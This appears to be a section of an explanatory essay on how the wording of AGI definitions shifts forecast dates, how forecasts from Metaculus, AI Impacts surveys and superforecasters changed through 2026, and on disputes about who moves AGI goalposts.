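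Sometimes people agree on the facts about a model but disagree about whether it is an AGI. Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did almost all short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical educated teenager. Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same model at 27 percent and wouldn't call it an AGI. Matuschak knew that GPT-4 had no lasting memory, and no experiment on it would settle whether a system without one can be an AGI.

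### How far the wording moves the date

These are the dates by which different groups thought each milestone would be as likely as not:

| Milestone | Forecasters | When they answered | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 users of a forecasting site | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| "General" AI | About 1,900 users of the same site | October 2026 | November 2030 |
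| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Machines can take over every occupation | AI researchers in the same survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Expert panel's AGI | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 |

The effect of wording is clearest in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the researchers' dates for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation were 56 years apart. Yet an occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. 80,000 Hours suggests that the researchers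 may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, where people might insist on a human, or may not have thought very carefully. AI Impacts also found the gap hard to explain. It seems to reflect how people answer questions more than what machines will be able to do.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave very different forecasts for different definitions of AGI. The tournament's four-part test resembled Metaculus's "general" question, but had Montezuma's Revenge in place of the car. The median superforecaster expected a system to pass by 2060. In a later survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, superforecasters gave it only a 13 percent chance by 2070. Much of this difference is sensible, because a system could pass the four tests and be unable to do most jobs. But other answers were inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance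 that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070 when the question used the term "transformative AI" for this, but only a 3 percent chance of the same growth by 2100.

The panel gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and its median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Someone who held both opinions would give AGI only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so their median without that assumption would be later.

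Even a careful review by 80,000 Hours mistakenly lists the 2022 superforecasters and Samotsvety as using Metaculus's definition, including the robotics requirement. The superforecasters required a system to learn a video game instead of building a car, and Samotsvety used its own Turing test. A reader comparing their forecast dates would think they differed only because the forecasters expected different rates of AI progress.

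### Disagreement about progress

AI experts' median forecast for the tournament's four-part test was 2046, 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same question, so most of that gap should reflect different expectations about how fast the technology will progress.

The same people, or similar people, can also answer the same question later. In surveys by AI Impacts, the median date for machines that do every task better than humans was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. On Metaculus, the median shown for the "general" question was June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, October 2032 in July and November 2030 by late October. The question's requirements, including the model car task, have not changed since June, so the forecasters seem to have changed their minds about progress.

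The median forecast for the "weakly general" question moved less steadily. It went from October 2027 to August 2028 between October 2025 and July 2026, and was back to September 2027 by late October. One explanation for the date moving later while models were improving is that the forecast also depends on whether anyone stages the required demonstration. A company has little commercial reason to show that its best model can play an old video game under the stated conditions.

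In the October forecast, a quarter of the probability for the weaker question fell before 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. The rules allow this because the question resolves to the date when a system's makers first described it publicly, even if judges accept it later. Many forecasters apparently thought that a qualifying system might already exist, even though nobody had shown that one passed.

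The more cautious forecasters also appear to have been underestimating progress. The expert panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In May, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, so the forecast had nearly come true with more than half the year left. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, though AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18.

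Part of the 20-year gap between the 2050 and 2030 medians comes from definitions, because the panel's is much more demanding than Metaculus's in most respects. The panel's members have also underestimated progress on at least one measure, so some of the gap probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Separating the two effects would require asking both groups both questions in the same month.

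The forecasts with the shortest timelines at the end of 2026 don't use the term AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. Zvi thinks 2027 is possible but less likely than not. These forecasters use the same milestone, so they disagree only about the pace of progress. But the milestone covers only AI research, so a system could meet it while knowing very little endocrinology.

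### Who moved the goalposts?

People on both sides of the argument accuse each other of changing the definition when the old one becomes inconvenient.

Sceptics are accused of dropping each test for AGI as soon as a machine passes it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting company Forrester, argues that people who deny that AGI is here keep moving the definition towards superintelligence. Forrester wrote down its own criteria in August 2025, defining AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. Writing the criteria down before announcing that AGI had arrived was a good precaution, but they don't specify how well a system must do any of these things, and "barely competent" can be interpreted in many ways.

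The older Metaculus question originally asked about "the first Artificial General Intelligence system" and now asks about a "weakly general" one. The new name is consistent with the original text, which warned that AGI was difficult to define and that the question set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another one on the site, so the change is a less clear case of moving the goalposts than it looks. The new name would have been much harder to defend if a model had passed the tests first.

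Marcus makes the opposite accusation, that companies and enthusiasts lower the standard so that they can declare success. In 2023 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two people he credits with coining the term, approved of the definition. Marcus contrasts it with OpenAI's economic definition, with the proposed test of $100 billion in profits, and with essays that discuss the effects of AGI without defining it. Greg Brockman's announcement of the AGI era, which left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, would fit the last category.

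The order of events doesn't fully support him. He treats the economic definition as a retreat from OpenAI's February 2023 statement that AGI meant systems "generally smarter than humans". But OpenAI had already used the economic definition in its 2018 Charter. The profit test is a better example of a lowered standard, if the news report was accurate.

Marcus also says that his goalposts have never moved, which seems true. But a stranger couldn't judge whether a system was as resourceful as a person without asking him what he meant. The tests he proposed with Ernest Davis in 2023 are much easier to judge. One was to follow the plot and the characters' motives in a film, and another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the upper end, they suggested turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Models have since done this for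 some very long proofs, but not for every proof. No language model is known to have passed the kitchen test.

Replacing a test that a machine has passed isn't always dishonest. People use a test because they think passing it goes along with the ability they care about, and a machine may pass without having that ability. For example, crowd workers preferred the small imitators of ChatGPT, which gave researchers a good reason to stop trusting that kind of judge. The charge of dishonesty is fairer when the only fault someone can find with the old test is that a machine passed it. It applies equally to an enthusiast who accepts a weaker test because a new model has just failed the stronger one.

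For the three-hour system, both sides could say in advance what would change their minds. A sceptic who thinks it lacks only lasting memory could agree to call it AGI if it remembered its patients and improved over six months of work. An enthusiast could agree that it isn't AGI if, after those six months, it still had to be reminded that one of its patients has Addison's disease.
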